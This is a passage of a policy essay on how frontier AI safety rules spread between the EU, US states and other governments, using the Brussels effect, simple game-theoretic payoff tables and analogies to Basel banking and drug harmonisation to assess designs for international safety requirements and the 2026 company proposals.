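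In *Exporting Standards*, Bradford (2014) applied the idea to the EU and set out the conditions under which it works. The jurisdiction needs a market large enough that companies will not leave, regulators with the skill and resources to write and enforce rules, and the political will to make those rules strict. The rules must apply to something that cannot easily move, such as consumers, rather than capital. Companies must also find it better to keep one standard than several. Bradford argues that if all these conditions hold, the strictest regulator's standard prevails even when other powerful governments disagree.

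In *The European Union in a globalised world* (2021), Bradford explains why companies may keep to one standard across markets. The reason may be legal, as with mergers. Two companies cannot merge in one country and stay separate in another, so a regulator that blocks a merger blocks it everywhere. Separating products by market may also be technically difficult or sacrifice economies of scale. A company may also not want customers elsewhere to learn that it protects Europeans better.

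In what Bradford calls the de facto Brussels effect, companies follow EU rules worldwide without any other government changing its law. In the de jure effect, other governments copy the EU's rules, sometimes because companies that already comply want their domestic competitors to have to comply too.

The EU meets most of these conditions for AI. Siegmann and Anderljung put its share of worldwide AI spending at between 5% and 20%, and consumers will not leave the EU to use a different chatbot. The Commission has an office to enforce the rules and can impose large fines. Political will is less certain since the Digital Omnibus delayed the high-risk duties, although it left those on general-purpose models unchanged. The condition that varies most is whether a developer can comply in one market only, which depends on the duty.

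### Which duties a developer can confine to one market

Siegmann and Anderljung compare complying in one market to forking a product into two versions. An early fork, such as training on different data, means running two expensive development processes side by side. A late fork can be as cheap as changing a setting. Tesla made a late fork when European rules on driver assistance changed, using a software update to limit Autopilot in Europe and leaving its cars elsewhere unchanged.

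Suppose a European rule requires a change in training that makes a developer's model slightly less useful. Selling the compliant model everywhere would lose the developer $50 million in sales outside Europe, but training a separate model for Europe would cost $200 million, so the developer does better by selling the compliant model everywhere. If it could meet the rule with a filter that runs only in Europe and costs $1 million, it would do that instead, and users elsewhere would see no change.

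| Duty | Can a developer confine it to one market? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Test a model for dangerous abilities | Hardly | The results describe the same model that it sells everywhere |
| Protect the weights from theft | Hardly | A thief who copies them from any site has the whole model |
| Follow rules on training data | Only by training a second model or withholding the first | The data shape the weights |
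| Publish a safety framework | No | Anyone can read it online |
| Undergo an audit of safety procedures | Partly | The same procedures apply to every launch, but the developer can limit who sees the findings |
| Report incidents to a regulator | Easily | A report to one government need not go to another |
| Apply content filters and refusals | Easily | The developer can set them by the user's location |
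| Label AI output or restrict features | Easily | Only the interface changes |
| Delay a launch | Easily | Developers already do this |

The row on filters and refusals is the most worrying, because these are among the main protections against misuse. OpenAI has given Britain's AI Security Institute versions of its models without the usual refusals, so developers can maintain versions with different safeguards. A company could refuse to help with weapons in France and relax the refusal in a country without a rule requiring it. It has strong reasons not to, because a person who gets help in one country can use it in another, and the company would be blamed wherever the attack happened. But those reasons come from reputation and liability, which vary between companies, rather than from the cost of making two versions.

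Rules that developers cannot easily follow in only one jurisdiction also protect people abroad, but may not inform them. If a developer tests a model to satisfy the EU's Code of Practice, Americans use a tested model too. However, the safety report goes to the AI Office, so Americans may never see the results. Europeans, by contrast, can read the documents that developers write for California under SB 53.

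Divisibility should also affect how hard companies lobby. A labelling rule raises a developer's costs only in the country that adopts it, whereas a rule that forces a change in training raises them everywhere. The developer therefore has more reason to fight the training rule and to threaten to withhold the model. Indivisibility strengthens the Brussels effect, but it also makes strict rules harder to pass. Bradford's theory explains what happens after a large market adopts a rule, but is less useful for predicting whether companies will persuade lawmakers to reject it.

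### The 2022 forecast and what followed

Siegmann and Anderljung published their forecast in August 2022, a few months before ChatGPT came out. They expected parts of the proposed AI Act to have both a de facto and a de jure Brussels effect, and thought a de facto effect most likely for medical devices, software that manages workers, and possibly the large models that other products depend on. They expected requirements on risk management, documentation, accuracy and cybersecurity to spread more readily than labels for chatbots.

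Nobody can yet test the prediction about medical devices and worker management, because the Omnibus postponed those duties until the end of 2027 or later. The prediction about large models looks more accurate. The Act covers them, and most of the leading developers signed the Code's safety chapter. When a signatory assesses a model for the EU, that assessment also covers the same model sold in Texas.

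It is much harder to show that the EU caused the change. In May 2024, more than a year before the Code came out, leading AI companies signed the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, voluntary promises to publish safety frameworks and withhold models that posed unacceptable risks. Research from the University of Oxford that CSIS cites found that companies' own frameworks matched the Code closely. This could be because the companies followed the Code or because it was based on what they were already doing, and both probably happened.

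Siegmann and Anderljung thought the EU was unlikely to influence US federal law directly. They considered a slower route more plausible, in which states such as California would adopt EU-like rules and companies would then ask Congress for something similar. Much of this has happened. Three states have passed frontier AI laws, OpenAI has asked Congress to build on them, and the draft Great American AI Act shares their core requirements.

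The claim that the states' rules came from Europe is the weak point. Siegmann and Anderljung themselves warn that similar laws do not prove influence, because two governments may be reacting to the same problem. CSIS doubts that a Brussels effect explains the resemblance. It traces the threshold of 10^26 operations to President Biden's executive order of October 2023. Most of the state bills copied that threshold, and EU negotiators used it as a benchmark while drafting their own chapter. President Trump has since revoked the order, but the threshold remains in state law. CSIS has an interest in this account, because it wants Congress to build on the state laws and an American origin makes that easier to argue for in Washington, but the dates support it.

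The strictest early proposal, SB 1047, also came from California. It included a shutdown requirement and duties for companies that provide computing power. CSIS reports that EU legislators never considered either measure, and experts told CSIS that even European supporters of AI safety would have found the bill too burdensome. The forecast that the United States was unlikely to be stricter than the EU held only because Governor Newsom vetoed the bill.

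CSIS describes the rules as evolving together, with many of the same people involved. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported SB 1047 and then led the Code's work on technical risk mitigation. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford was vice-chair of the Code's transparency group and a lead writer of the report that Newsom commissioned after the veto. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta gave their views in nearly every process. Carruthers and Lamoreaux found a similar pattern in other industries, where rules converged through imitation and deliberate coordination more often than through competition for business.

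### What nine frameworks have in common

CSIS compared nine frameworks in an analysis that runs to June 2026. Six were state bills: California's SB 1047 and SB 53, the RAISE Act, Illinois's SB 315, and bills pending in Michigan and Massachusetts. The others were the safety chapter of the EU's Code, the Seoul commitments, and a transparency framework that Anthropic proposed to legislators.

Under all nine proposals, developers would write a safety framework, publish at least part of it, assess their models' risks, and take measures to reduce those risks. All except Anthropic's include security measures, an omission CSIS found surprising given how valuable model weights are. Most also protect whistleblowers.

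The frameworks differ much more in scope. The EU's rules cover smaller models and more kinds of harm than the states' rules do, and they require developers to report serious environmental damage as an incident. Illinois and Michigan place duties on outside evaluators as well as developers, which CSIS fears could discourage independent researchers from evaluating models.

Legislators dropped most of the stricter provisions, including New York's ban on releasing dangerous models and the outside evaluation requirement that was briefly in the SB 53 bill. Illinois's audit requirement is the main exception. No newer state bill has SB 1047's shutdown requirement.

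This can be read as upward convergence. When Altman testified to the Senate in 2023, no jurisdiction had binding safety rules for frontier models. Now the EU and three large American states have them, and a company that breaks its own framework can be fined. These rules also require more than many companies were doing. CSIS cites a 2025 index by the Future of Life Institute in which only three of seven developers reported substantive testing for dangerous abilities linked to large-scale risks. SaferAI, which rates companies' risk management, gave the best of them 34%. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Newsom commissioned, likewise found that the industry had not settled on norms for transparency, so a duty to publish makes some difference.

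The less flattering reading is that governments converged on what the leading companies had already agreed to do. The four shared measures closely resemble the Seoul commitments, and most of the dropped provisions were ones the companies had opposed. CSIS itself calls the result a minimum common denominator. It also suggests that SB 53 had a "lock-in effect", because once California had passed a version that most companies could accept, the New York and Massachusetts texts quickly became more like it.

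The nine frameworks also don't represent nine independent judgments that these four measures are the right ones. Six are American bills whose sponsors borrowed from one another, one is a company's own proposal, and the Seoul commitments are promises by companies.

*The Race to the Middle* (2025), a *Notre Dame Law Review* article, offers a theory that fits the states better than a race to the bottom or a race to the top. It argues that states often settle on mainstream rules because companies want regimes they know, compatible rules become more useful as more states adopt them, and ordinary rules are less likely to provoke federal intervention. New York's RAISE Act is a good example, since the state brought it into line with California's law just after President Trump's order against state AI laws.

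The second reading describes the content of the rules better, and the first is right about their legal force. The laws mostly turn promises into obligations for a developer that already had a good safety framework, while a careless developer has to do new work. They don't require either developer to stop at a particular level of risk. CSIS points out that when Anthropic decided in April 2026 not to release its Mythos model publicly, no authority could have forced it to withhold the model. The Commission now could, but only in the EU.

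Convergence can also stop standards from rising further. If every state copies California's SB 53, companies know which rule to defend, and a legislator who proposes a stricter one has to explain why their state should be different. Illinois still added audit requirements, which raised the common standard.

### Rivalry with China

The strongest pressure for looser rules may come from competition with China rather than from companies moving. Some politicians and companies argue that safety rules slow American developers, that Chinese developers will not accept the same limits, and that the United States would be less secure if China took the lead. Supporters of the proposed 2025 moratorium on state AI laws used this argument. In February 2025, Vice President Vance said at the Paris summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry as it was taking off. In March, OpenAI warned the White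 House of a Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030".

If two governments each believe that their own caution would help the other, they could weaken their rules. This resembles a race to the bottom, but it doesn't require mobile firms or expensive rules. It could therefore happen even in a country that every developer wants to stay in.

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) accepts for the sake of argument that the countries are competing and asks whether deregulation would help. Abiri identifies three assumptions behind the claim that it would: that a lead would last, that regulation slows developers significantly, and that the extra speed makes a country safer overall.

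Abiri notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months, which shows how quickly a lead can shrink. But benchmark scores are a narrow measure, and a brief lead could still be valuable if the leading country used its models to speed up its research. Abiri also argues that clear rules reduce uncertainty for investors, and cites research that found environmental regulation generally had small effects on competitiveness, though environmental rules are an imperfect guide to AI. Abiri's argument is convincing for rules that require developers to publish a framework, but much less so for rules that delay a model for months.

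The third assumption matters most. Abiri argues that deregulation makes a country less safe, because models without safeguards help hostile governments spread propaganda and could eventually help small groups make biological weapons. If capabilities spread as quickly as Abiri believes, an American model that anyone can misuse endangers Americans too. But the same premise also supports the case for deregulation. If Chinese developers soon match American models, American safeguards cannot stop someone from using a Chinese model instead, so a rule in one country provides only part of the safety it is meant to provide.

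Rivalry between countries can loosen some rules and tighten others. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan, which CSIS describes as deregulatory, uses the word "security" 55 times and warns against the theft of American models. The administration opposed state safety laws but also restricted foreigners' access to Mythos. A country that fears a rival has good reason to require strong protection for model weights, a duty that a developer can hardly confine to a single market. China also regulates AI. Siegmann and Anderljung noted in 2022 that it had introduced rules on recommendation algorithms before the EU.

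Rivalry therefore gives a government the least reason to drop rules that don't slow development, such as incident reporting, or that protect its lead, such as security requirements. It gives a much stronger reason to reject a duty to delay a powerful model, because a country that accepts one alone bears the whole burden of waiting while its rival continues.

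## What this implies for international safety requirements

A government that fears a rival is reluctant to accept a costly safety rule alone. An international agreement can help only if it changes what each government expects the other to do, or what each gains by staying lax.

### Two governments and one rule

Suppose two governments are each deciding whether to adopt a strict safety rule for frontier models. The table shows how much each government values each outcome under three assumptions.

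| Assumption | Both strict | Only one strict: the strict government | Only one strict: its lax rival | Both lax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic case | 4 each | −2 | 3 | 0 each |
| A lead in AI is worth more | 4 each | −2 | 5 | 0 each |
| Selling in the strict market requires compliance | 4 each | 3 | 1 | 0 each |

In the basic case, a government does best by matching its rival. Against a strict rival, it gets 4 by being strict and 3 by being lax. Against a lax one, it gets −2 by being strict and 0 by being lax. If p is the chance that the rival will be strict, the expected value of being strict is 4p − 2(1 − p), or 6p − 2, and the expected value of being lax is 3p, so being strict is the better choice only if p is above two thirds. Two governments that would both prefer strict rules can therefore end up with lax ones because neither trusts the other enough. An agreement helps by making each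 side's intentions more believable.

When a lead in AI is worth more than in the basic case, trust no longer helps. Even a government certain that its rival will be strict gets 5 by being lax and only 4 by being strict, so both governments choose to be lax and end up with 0. An agreement would need to impose a penalty of more than 1 on whichever government broke it, which would restore the basic case.

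Under the last assumption, the strict government requires every model sold in its market to comply, wherever the developer trained it. Foreign developers follow the rule to sell there, so the strict government gets 3 even if its rival is lax. Being strict is now better whatever the rival does (4 against 1 if the rival is strict, 3 against 0 if it is lax), so neither government has to trust the other.

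Most existing rules on frontier models are of this last kind. They work fairly well for a market as large as the EU or the United States, but badly for a small one, which a developer could leave without losing much. They also do little about models that a company uses only in-house, or about how fast companies develop new ones. Governments need each other's agreement most on those subjects, where the payoffs look more like those in the first two rows.

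### How the first Basel accord came about

In the 1980s, after Latin American governments defaulted on large loans, American officials wanted banks to hold more capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses. The banks objected that stricter American rules would worsen the already tough competition they faced from Japanese banks. Congress responded by linking higher requirements to the completion of an international agreement, according to a Cato Institute article on financial regulation.

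Kapstein (1989), in *Resolving the regulator's dilemma*, traces the international talks to new financial products, which had made national regulation largely ineffective for global banks, and to officials' better understanding of the risks. But the Basel Committee's members disagreed about what should count as capital. In January 1987 American and British regulators announced their own common standard. Because they controlled access to New York and London, banks from other countries had to expect the standard to apply to them whether or not their governments agreed. Japan reached an agreement with the two countries within the year, and the committee completed the accord in 1988. It required banks to hold capital worth at least 8% of their risk-weighted assets.

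The American and British regulators had in effect moved from the first row of the table to the last. Scholars disagree about whether everyone gained. Kapstein starts from a problem that governments shared, while Oatley and Nabors (1998), in *Redistributive Cooperation*, argue that American domestic politics lay behind the accord and that governments sometimes design international institutions to shift wealth from one country to another. They say agreement came only after the United States had used its financial market power to eliminate the "regulatory status quo".

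Changing the payoffs shows how that can work. Suppose Japan valued the old situation, in which its banks could grow quickly on little capital, at 3 and a common standard at 2, so it would not have volunteered to sign. Once staying outside was worth only 1, because its banks might lose access to New York and London, it did better by signing, though it was still worse off than at the start. A government that signs for this reason has a motive to apply the rules loosely afterwards. A second Cato Institute paper reports wide criticism that the accord failed in its aims of making banks sounder and competition between them fairer.

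For frontier AI, the equivalent pair would be the United States and the EU, since few developers could give up both markets. A deal between the two would need far fewer signatures than a treaty. But the EU has binding rules and Congress has passed none, so there is no American standard to match with the European one.

### Drug regulators and the industry's seat at the table

Drug regulators harmonised their rules with much less pressure. In 1990 regulators and industry associations from Europe, Japan and the United States founded the International Conference on Harmonisation, now the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH). Companies had been repeating similar tests, many of them on animals, because each regulator wanted its own. Experts from the agencies and the companies draft the ICH's guidelines together, but only the regulators give final approval, and each then applies the guidelines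 in its own jurisdiction. The ICH also produced a common format for drug applications, so a company can prepare most of its application once.

Agreement did not require threats, because all three regulators were already strict. They disagreed mostly about which tests to require, and settling on one set saved everyone money. Including the industry made sense because it ran the tests and held most of the data.

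Including the drug industry gave it influence over how strict the tests should be. John Abraham, whose interviews in the 1990s found that drug regulators feared competition for fees, examined the ICH's toxicology guidelines with Tim Reed in 2002. They argued that regulators and companies had used the language of scientific progress to justify looser safety testing, such as cutting the longest routine toxicity study in rodents from twelve months to six. The ICH defended the shorter study on the grounds that the extra six months rarely revealed anything important. That may be right, but patient groups and the many countries that later adopted the guidelines had no seat from which to question it.

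Frontier AI has the same division of knowledge, since the developers know most about how to test their models. Governments could let them help write the test methods, such as how to measure whether a model gives useful help with a biological weapon. The case for involving them is weaker when deciding which results are too dangerous for release, because they have an obvious stake in the answer.

### Minimum floors

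The simplest design for international AI safety requirements is a minimum that governments agree to impose on developers, with each free to require more. The first version could consist of the measures that the EU and the American states already share, such as a published safety framework.

An international floor weakens companies' threats to leave, because a company that left one member would face the same duties in the next. It also makes it harder to argue that a rule would put domestic companies at a disadvantage. But every government has to write the floor into its own law, and banks won their delays to Basel III at that stage.

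Governments could reduce the fear of going first by having the duties take effect only once countries with, say, 70% of the AI market had adopted them, so that no government would be strict alone. But any country with more than 30% of the market could then block the duties for everyone by not ratifying, and companies would know which government to lobby.

Companies may also try to make the international minimum requirements the maximum that members can impose. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the full text of its June blueprint, OpenAI calls the three state laws a foundation for federal legislation and "not its endpoint". It also asks Congress to preempt state laws on the same risks once a federal framework exists. A developer could ask for the same treatment under an international agreement, so the agreement would need to state that members may set stricter requirements.

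### Mutual recognition with government-chosen assessors

Under mutual recognition, a developer would go through one assessment and every member would accept the result. This suits frontier AI because qualified testers are scarce and giving outsiders access to models is a security risk. But a developer can then enter every market through one lenient assessor, as happened with medical devices in Europe.

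Governments could remove the developer's choice of assessor by assigning assessors themselves, for example by lot from an approved list, and paying them from a fee that each developer owes regardless of which assessor it gets. Assignment also shows which assessors are lenient, as it did when state and federal examiners took turns rating American banks.

The companies have not asked for this. Under OpenAI's blueprint, each large developer would "retain" an auditor every year, with common standards that let an audit count in several jurisdictions. The developer would apparently choose the auditor, and this arrangement would be close to the European device system. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei would accept either a government agency or private assessors that the government authorises and inspects, but he does not say who would choose among the assessors.

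Even if governments choose the assessors, a company can still choose the country. It could apply where the agency is quickest or the ministers friendliest, as drug companies can when they pick a lead agency. Members could close this gap too by assigning developers to countries under a fixed rule and repeating a sample of one another's tests. They would still have to decide which outside systems count as equivalent, and that decision would attract lobbying. In 2025, for example, OpenAI asked California to accept a voluntary federal agreement in place of the state's own requirements.

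### Certifying countries

In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Robert Trager and colleagues proposed an international organisation that would certify countries rather than companies or models. It would check whether a country's laws and regulators met agreed standards for overseeing AI. Members would refuse to import goods that relied on AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries advanced chips.

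Aviation works in a similar way. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) checks whether a foreign government supervises its airlines to the international standard, and airlines from countries that fail cannot add new American routes. This applies whatever an airline's own record, so airlines have a reason to want a competent regulator at home.

Certification would stop developers from avoiding strict rules by training models in a lax country, because they could not sell the results in certified countries. It would also put governments in the last row of the table, where being strict is the better choice regardless. But it would be hard to enforce on goods, since nobody can tell by looking at a car or a drug whether an uncertified model helped to design it. Companies could also keep lobbying at home for weak enforcement of laws that are strict as written.

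The other weakness is political. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) recommends the Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering, as a model because countries that ignore it risk being blacklisted. In 2025 the blacklist was North Korea, Iran and Myanmar. An AI certifier might likewise find it easy to fail a small country but very hard to fail the United States, where most frontier developers are.

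### A central body

A central body could go further and supervise national regulators continuously. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests an International AI Agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear facilities. It would harmonise and monitor domestic rules based on how much computing power a developer uses. A companion agreement would add certification, since countries without an approved regime could not import advanced chips.

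If a single international body set safety requirements, companies that lost a fight over a rule would have no second international forum in which to reopen it. They would also gain far more by capturing that body, because a single success there would apply everywhere. They could still lobby member governments to limit its budget or powers, and fight over how each country applied its decisions.

### Verification

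All these designs depend on governments being able to check what happens in one another's countries. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the scale of AI training and check compliance mainly by tracking chips. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, sets out what this would involve:

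- Governments ban training runs above a set amount of computing power.
- They move all large clusters of AI chips into data centres that inspectors can monitor.
- Monitoring devices on the hardware check that nobody is using the chips for banned training.
- Governments track new chips from the factory, so that only monitored data centres receive them.
- They restrict research that would let developers reach the same abilities with less computing power.

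This is possible now because a few factories make almost all advanced chips, and most of the chips are in a small number of large data centres. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, but he describes considerable difficulties. Governments may refuse to let a rival's inspectors into military data centres. If neither side trusts the monitoring devices, the last resort is to switch the chips off and let the other side's inspectors confirm it.

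Verification would stop a developer from moving a large training run to a hidden site or misreporting its size, but companies could still lobby over the threshold. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed for a given level of ability falls by between 3 and 60 times a year. At the slowest rate, matching a model trained with 10^26 operations today would take about 10^25 operations in two years, and at the fastest about 3 × 10^22. Some institution would need the power to keep lowering the threshold, and companies would have good reason to lobby it each time.

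Governments that want only published frameworks and incident reports can use lighter checks. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that governments should require other frontier companies to give outside evaluators the inside access that Anthropic has promised. These evaluators could check whether a company follows its own framework, but they could not show one government what another government's laboratories are doing.

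### What the companies proposed in 2026

In May 2023 OpenAI's leaders called for a body like the IAEA to oversee superintelligence. In May 2026 Chris Lehane of OpenAI told reporters that the United States could use its lead to build a global body that might include China, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026). On 17 June the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had lunch with G7 leaders in Evian, France. They discussed a forum, possibly led by the United States, that would set global standards for advanced models, according to Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026).

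Each of the three chief executives published a plan that summer. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) describes Altman's, which appeared in the *Financial Times*. Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, proposed an American standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private, industry-funded organisation that regulates American stockbrokers under government supervision. Amodei used the FAA as a model in his June essay.

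| | Altman | Hassabis | Amodei |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institution | A US-led international forum | A US standards body, funded mostly by industry and overseen by the federal government | Government-backed testing, coordinated by a coalition of democracies |
| Power over releases | Access to the technology for countries and companies that follow the rules | Voluntary review up to 30 days before release, later a condition of selling in the US | Government can block a model for any of four kinds of risk |
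| Other countries | Can take part if they accept the standards | The US body would be a starting point for shared standards | Can join if they meet the standards; adversaries outside get no advanced chips |

The plans won support quickly. Supporters of Hassabis's plan include Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella (Fortune, 2026), as well as Elon Musk and Anthropic's Jack Clark (Axios, *AI godfathers converge on regulations*). Hassabis wanted the body to be running before the end of the year (Axios, *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). Three days after his essay came out, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a proposal based on FINRA (cited in Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, Council on Foreign Relations).

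In September, six AI companies signed a much lighter, voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

### Whether asking for an international body is venue shopping

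There are reasons to suspect that it is. All three chief executives want the United States to set the terms, as Axios points out, and the federal government has so far imposed fewer binding duties on them than Brussels or Sacramento. Brookings, which receives money from Google and Meta and is not an obvious opponent of the industry, calls the companies' offer to the G7 self-serving because they gain from uniform rules. It warns that a process limited to technical standards would give governments cover "to appear to be doing something", and recommends accepting the offer if civil society and governments help write the standards and the result is enforceable. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questions whether the industry should police itself and notes that Anthropic is winning the race that Amodei wants to slow. A coordinated slowdown could help the company stay ahead.

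A developer's request for an international body could also have a more innocent explanation. In the game, a developer that wants strict rules but fears that its rivals will escape them would make the same request. The request alone is therefore weak evidence of motive. Better evidence is whether the company accepts binding duties at home in the meantime, and whether it wants the new body to displace stricter rules that already exist.

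Anthropic does best on both questions. Amodei wants the American government to have the power to block releases now, and writes that each member of his coalition would keep full authority over its own affairs. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) also outlines American legislation, including speed limits on AI that builds better AI. His proposal to deny chips to countries outside the coalition would also serve Anthropic's commercial interests by holding back its Chinese competitors.

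Hassabis's plan is voluntary at first and has no date for becoming compulsory. A company could stay in the voluntary stage for years by arguing that the tests were not yet reliable. Once compulsory, the plan would cover models from any country, open or closed. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading laboratories, which none of the three American state laws provides for. A developer could not take its fees to a rival body, as device makers can in Europe. The main risk would be the companies' collective influence over the single body they fund.

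OpenAI's position is the most mixed. Altman wrote that the forum could act as "a governance mechanism over the labs". A month earlier, OpenAI had asked in its blueprint for compulsory federal testing of the most capable models. It said, however, that the testing centre should not approve or block releases, and that a developer could go ahead if the centre missed its deadline. OpenAI was therefore offering broader authority to a forum that did not exist than to the centre already testing its models. By September, however, Lehane was asking Congress for binding rules and calling for compatible international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop.

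Companies can also use venue shopping to get stricter rules. Drug companies moved patent negotiations from a United Nations agency to trade talks to get stronger protection, which held back their competitors. Critics of the AI plans fear a similar effect, because the largest developers already have the lawyers and security staff to get through a complicated certification process and startups do not. Exempting models below the frontier, as Hassabis proposes, would address much of this objection.

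The clearest sign of venue shopping would be a developer asking the EU or California to postpone a duty because an international standard was being developed. None of the three plans contains such a request. However, bank lobbyists made a similar argument about other countries' rules, and AI developers could easily copy it.

### Talks in late 2026

The United States and China have made the most progress, though it is limited. At a summit in Beijing in May, they agreed to start new talks on AI safety (Chow 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). By September they had held a first dialogue, while President Trump publicly rejected AI guardrails, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg 2026). They also discussed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust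 deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, found experts hopeful about cooperation on cybersecurity and crisis management, despite American accusations that China steals AI technology.

Trump and Xi Jinping ended their summit in Washington that month without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*). But both governments then published short texts that set up a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The two texts, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), match closely, except that the White House calls the subject "super intelligence" and Beijing calls it AI.

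An incident channel lets a government learn that its rival has had an accident, but it doesn't set a floor, certify safety or provide for inspections. In the game, it does little by itself to raise trust above two thirds, because it doesn't show whether the rival is strict. It could do more over time, because a government that reports an embarrassing accident it could have hidden gives its rival some reason to believe its other statements.

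Export controls can work against international safety requirements. Amodei wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping advanced chips from it. Withholding chips gives the United States leverage and slows a competitor, but it also gives China a strong reason to build its own chip industry. A second supply chain would make the tracking that Barnett describes depend much more on Chinese cooperation.

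After Democrats won Congress in November, the EU renewed its push for a global pact, according to a *Financial Times* report that Uuk summarises. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, said that working with Congress offered a chance to discuss the pact but would take time. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, said the EU was raising the issue in the G7, the G20 and the United Nations. Governments therefore shop for forums too. The EU has had little success with the White House, and its strongest asset is probably still its own law, which binds American developers without American consent.

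Canada has proposed an international Technology Stability Board. The name recalls the Financial Stability Board, which the G20 set up after the 2008 financial crisis to coordinate national regulators. That board cannot bind its members, so a close copy would help governments share information about AI but leave them to enforce the rules themselves.

### One body or many

The G7, the G20, the United Nations, a US–China channel and a Canadian board could all end up dealing with frontier AI. In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020), Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp considered whether that would be bad. A single body would have more political weight, avoid duplicated work and make it cheaper for poorer countries to take part. It would also be slow and hard to reform, and might have to choose between strict rules and wide membership. They concluded that a well-designed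 central body could be better than a scattered system, but that locking in a bad one could be worse.

They also saw that forum shopping can help as well as harm. When talks on landmines stalled in a United Nations forum in the 1990s, Canada and other willing governments moved to a separate forum and agreed on a ban there in the Ottawa treaty of 1997.

Having several bodies can help or hinder a company, depending on whether it must satisfy one of them or all of them. Suppose each body has a 0.3 chance of being lenient. If the company can choose among three bodies, the chance that at least one is lenient is 1 − 0.7³, or about 0.66. If it must satisfy all three, the chance that all are lenient is 0.3³, or about 0.03. These figures assume that the bodies decide independently. If the same lobbying sways all three, both chances are close to 0.3.

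American banks could choose among supervisors, and device makers can choose among notified bodies. Frontier developers today mostly have to satisfy every jurisdiction where they sell, which protects the public better but costs more and ties up scarce evaluators. Full mutual recognition would cut those costs by letting one approval count everywhere, but it would also give developers the kind of choice that banks had. Governments could avoid this by sharing the results of one thorough evaluation, done by assessors they had chosen, and each deciding for itself whether the results were good enough.
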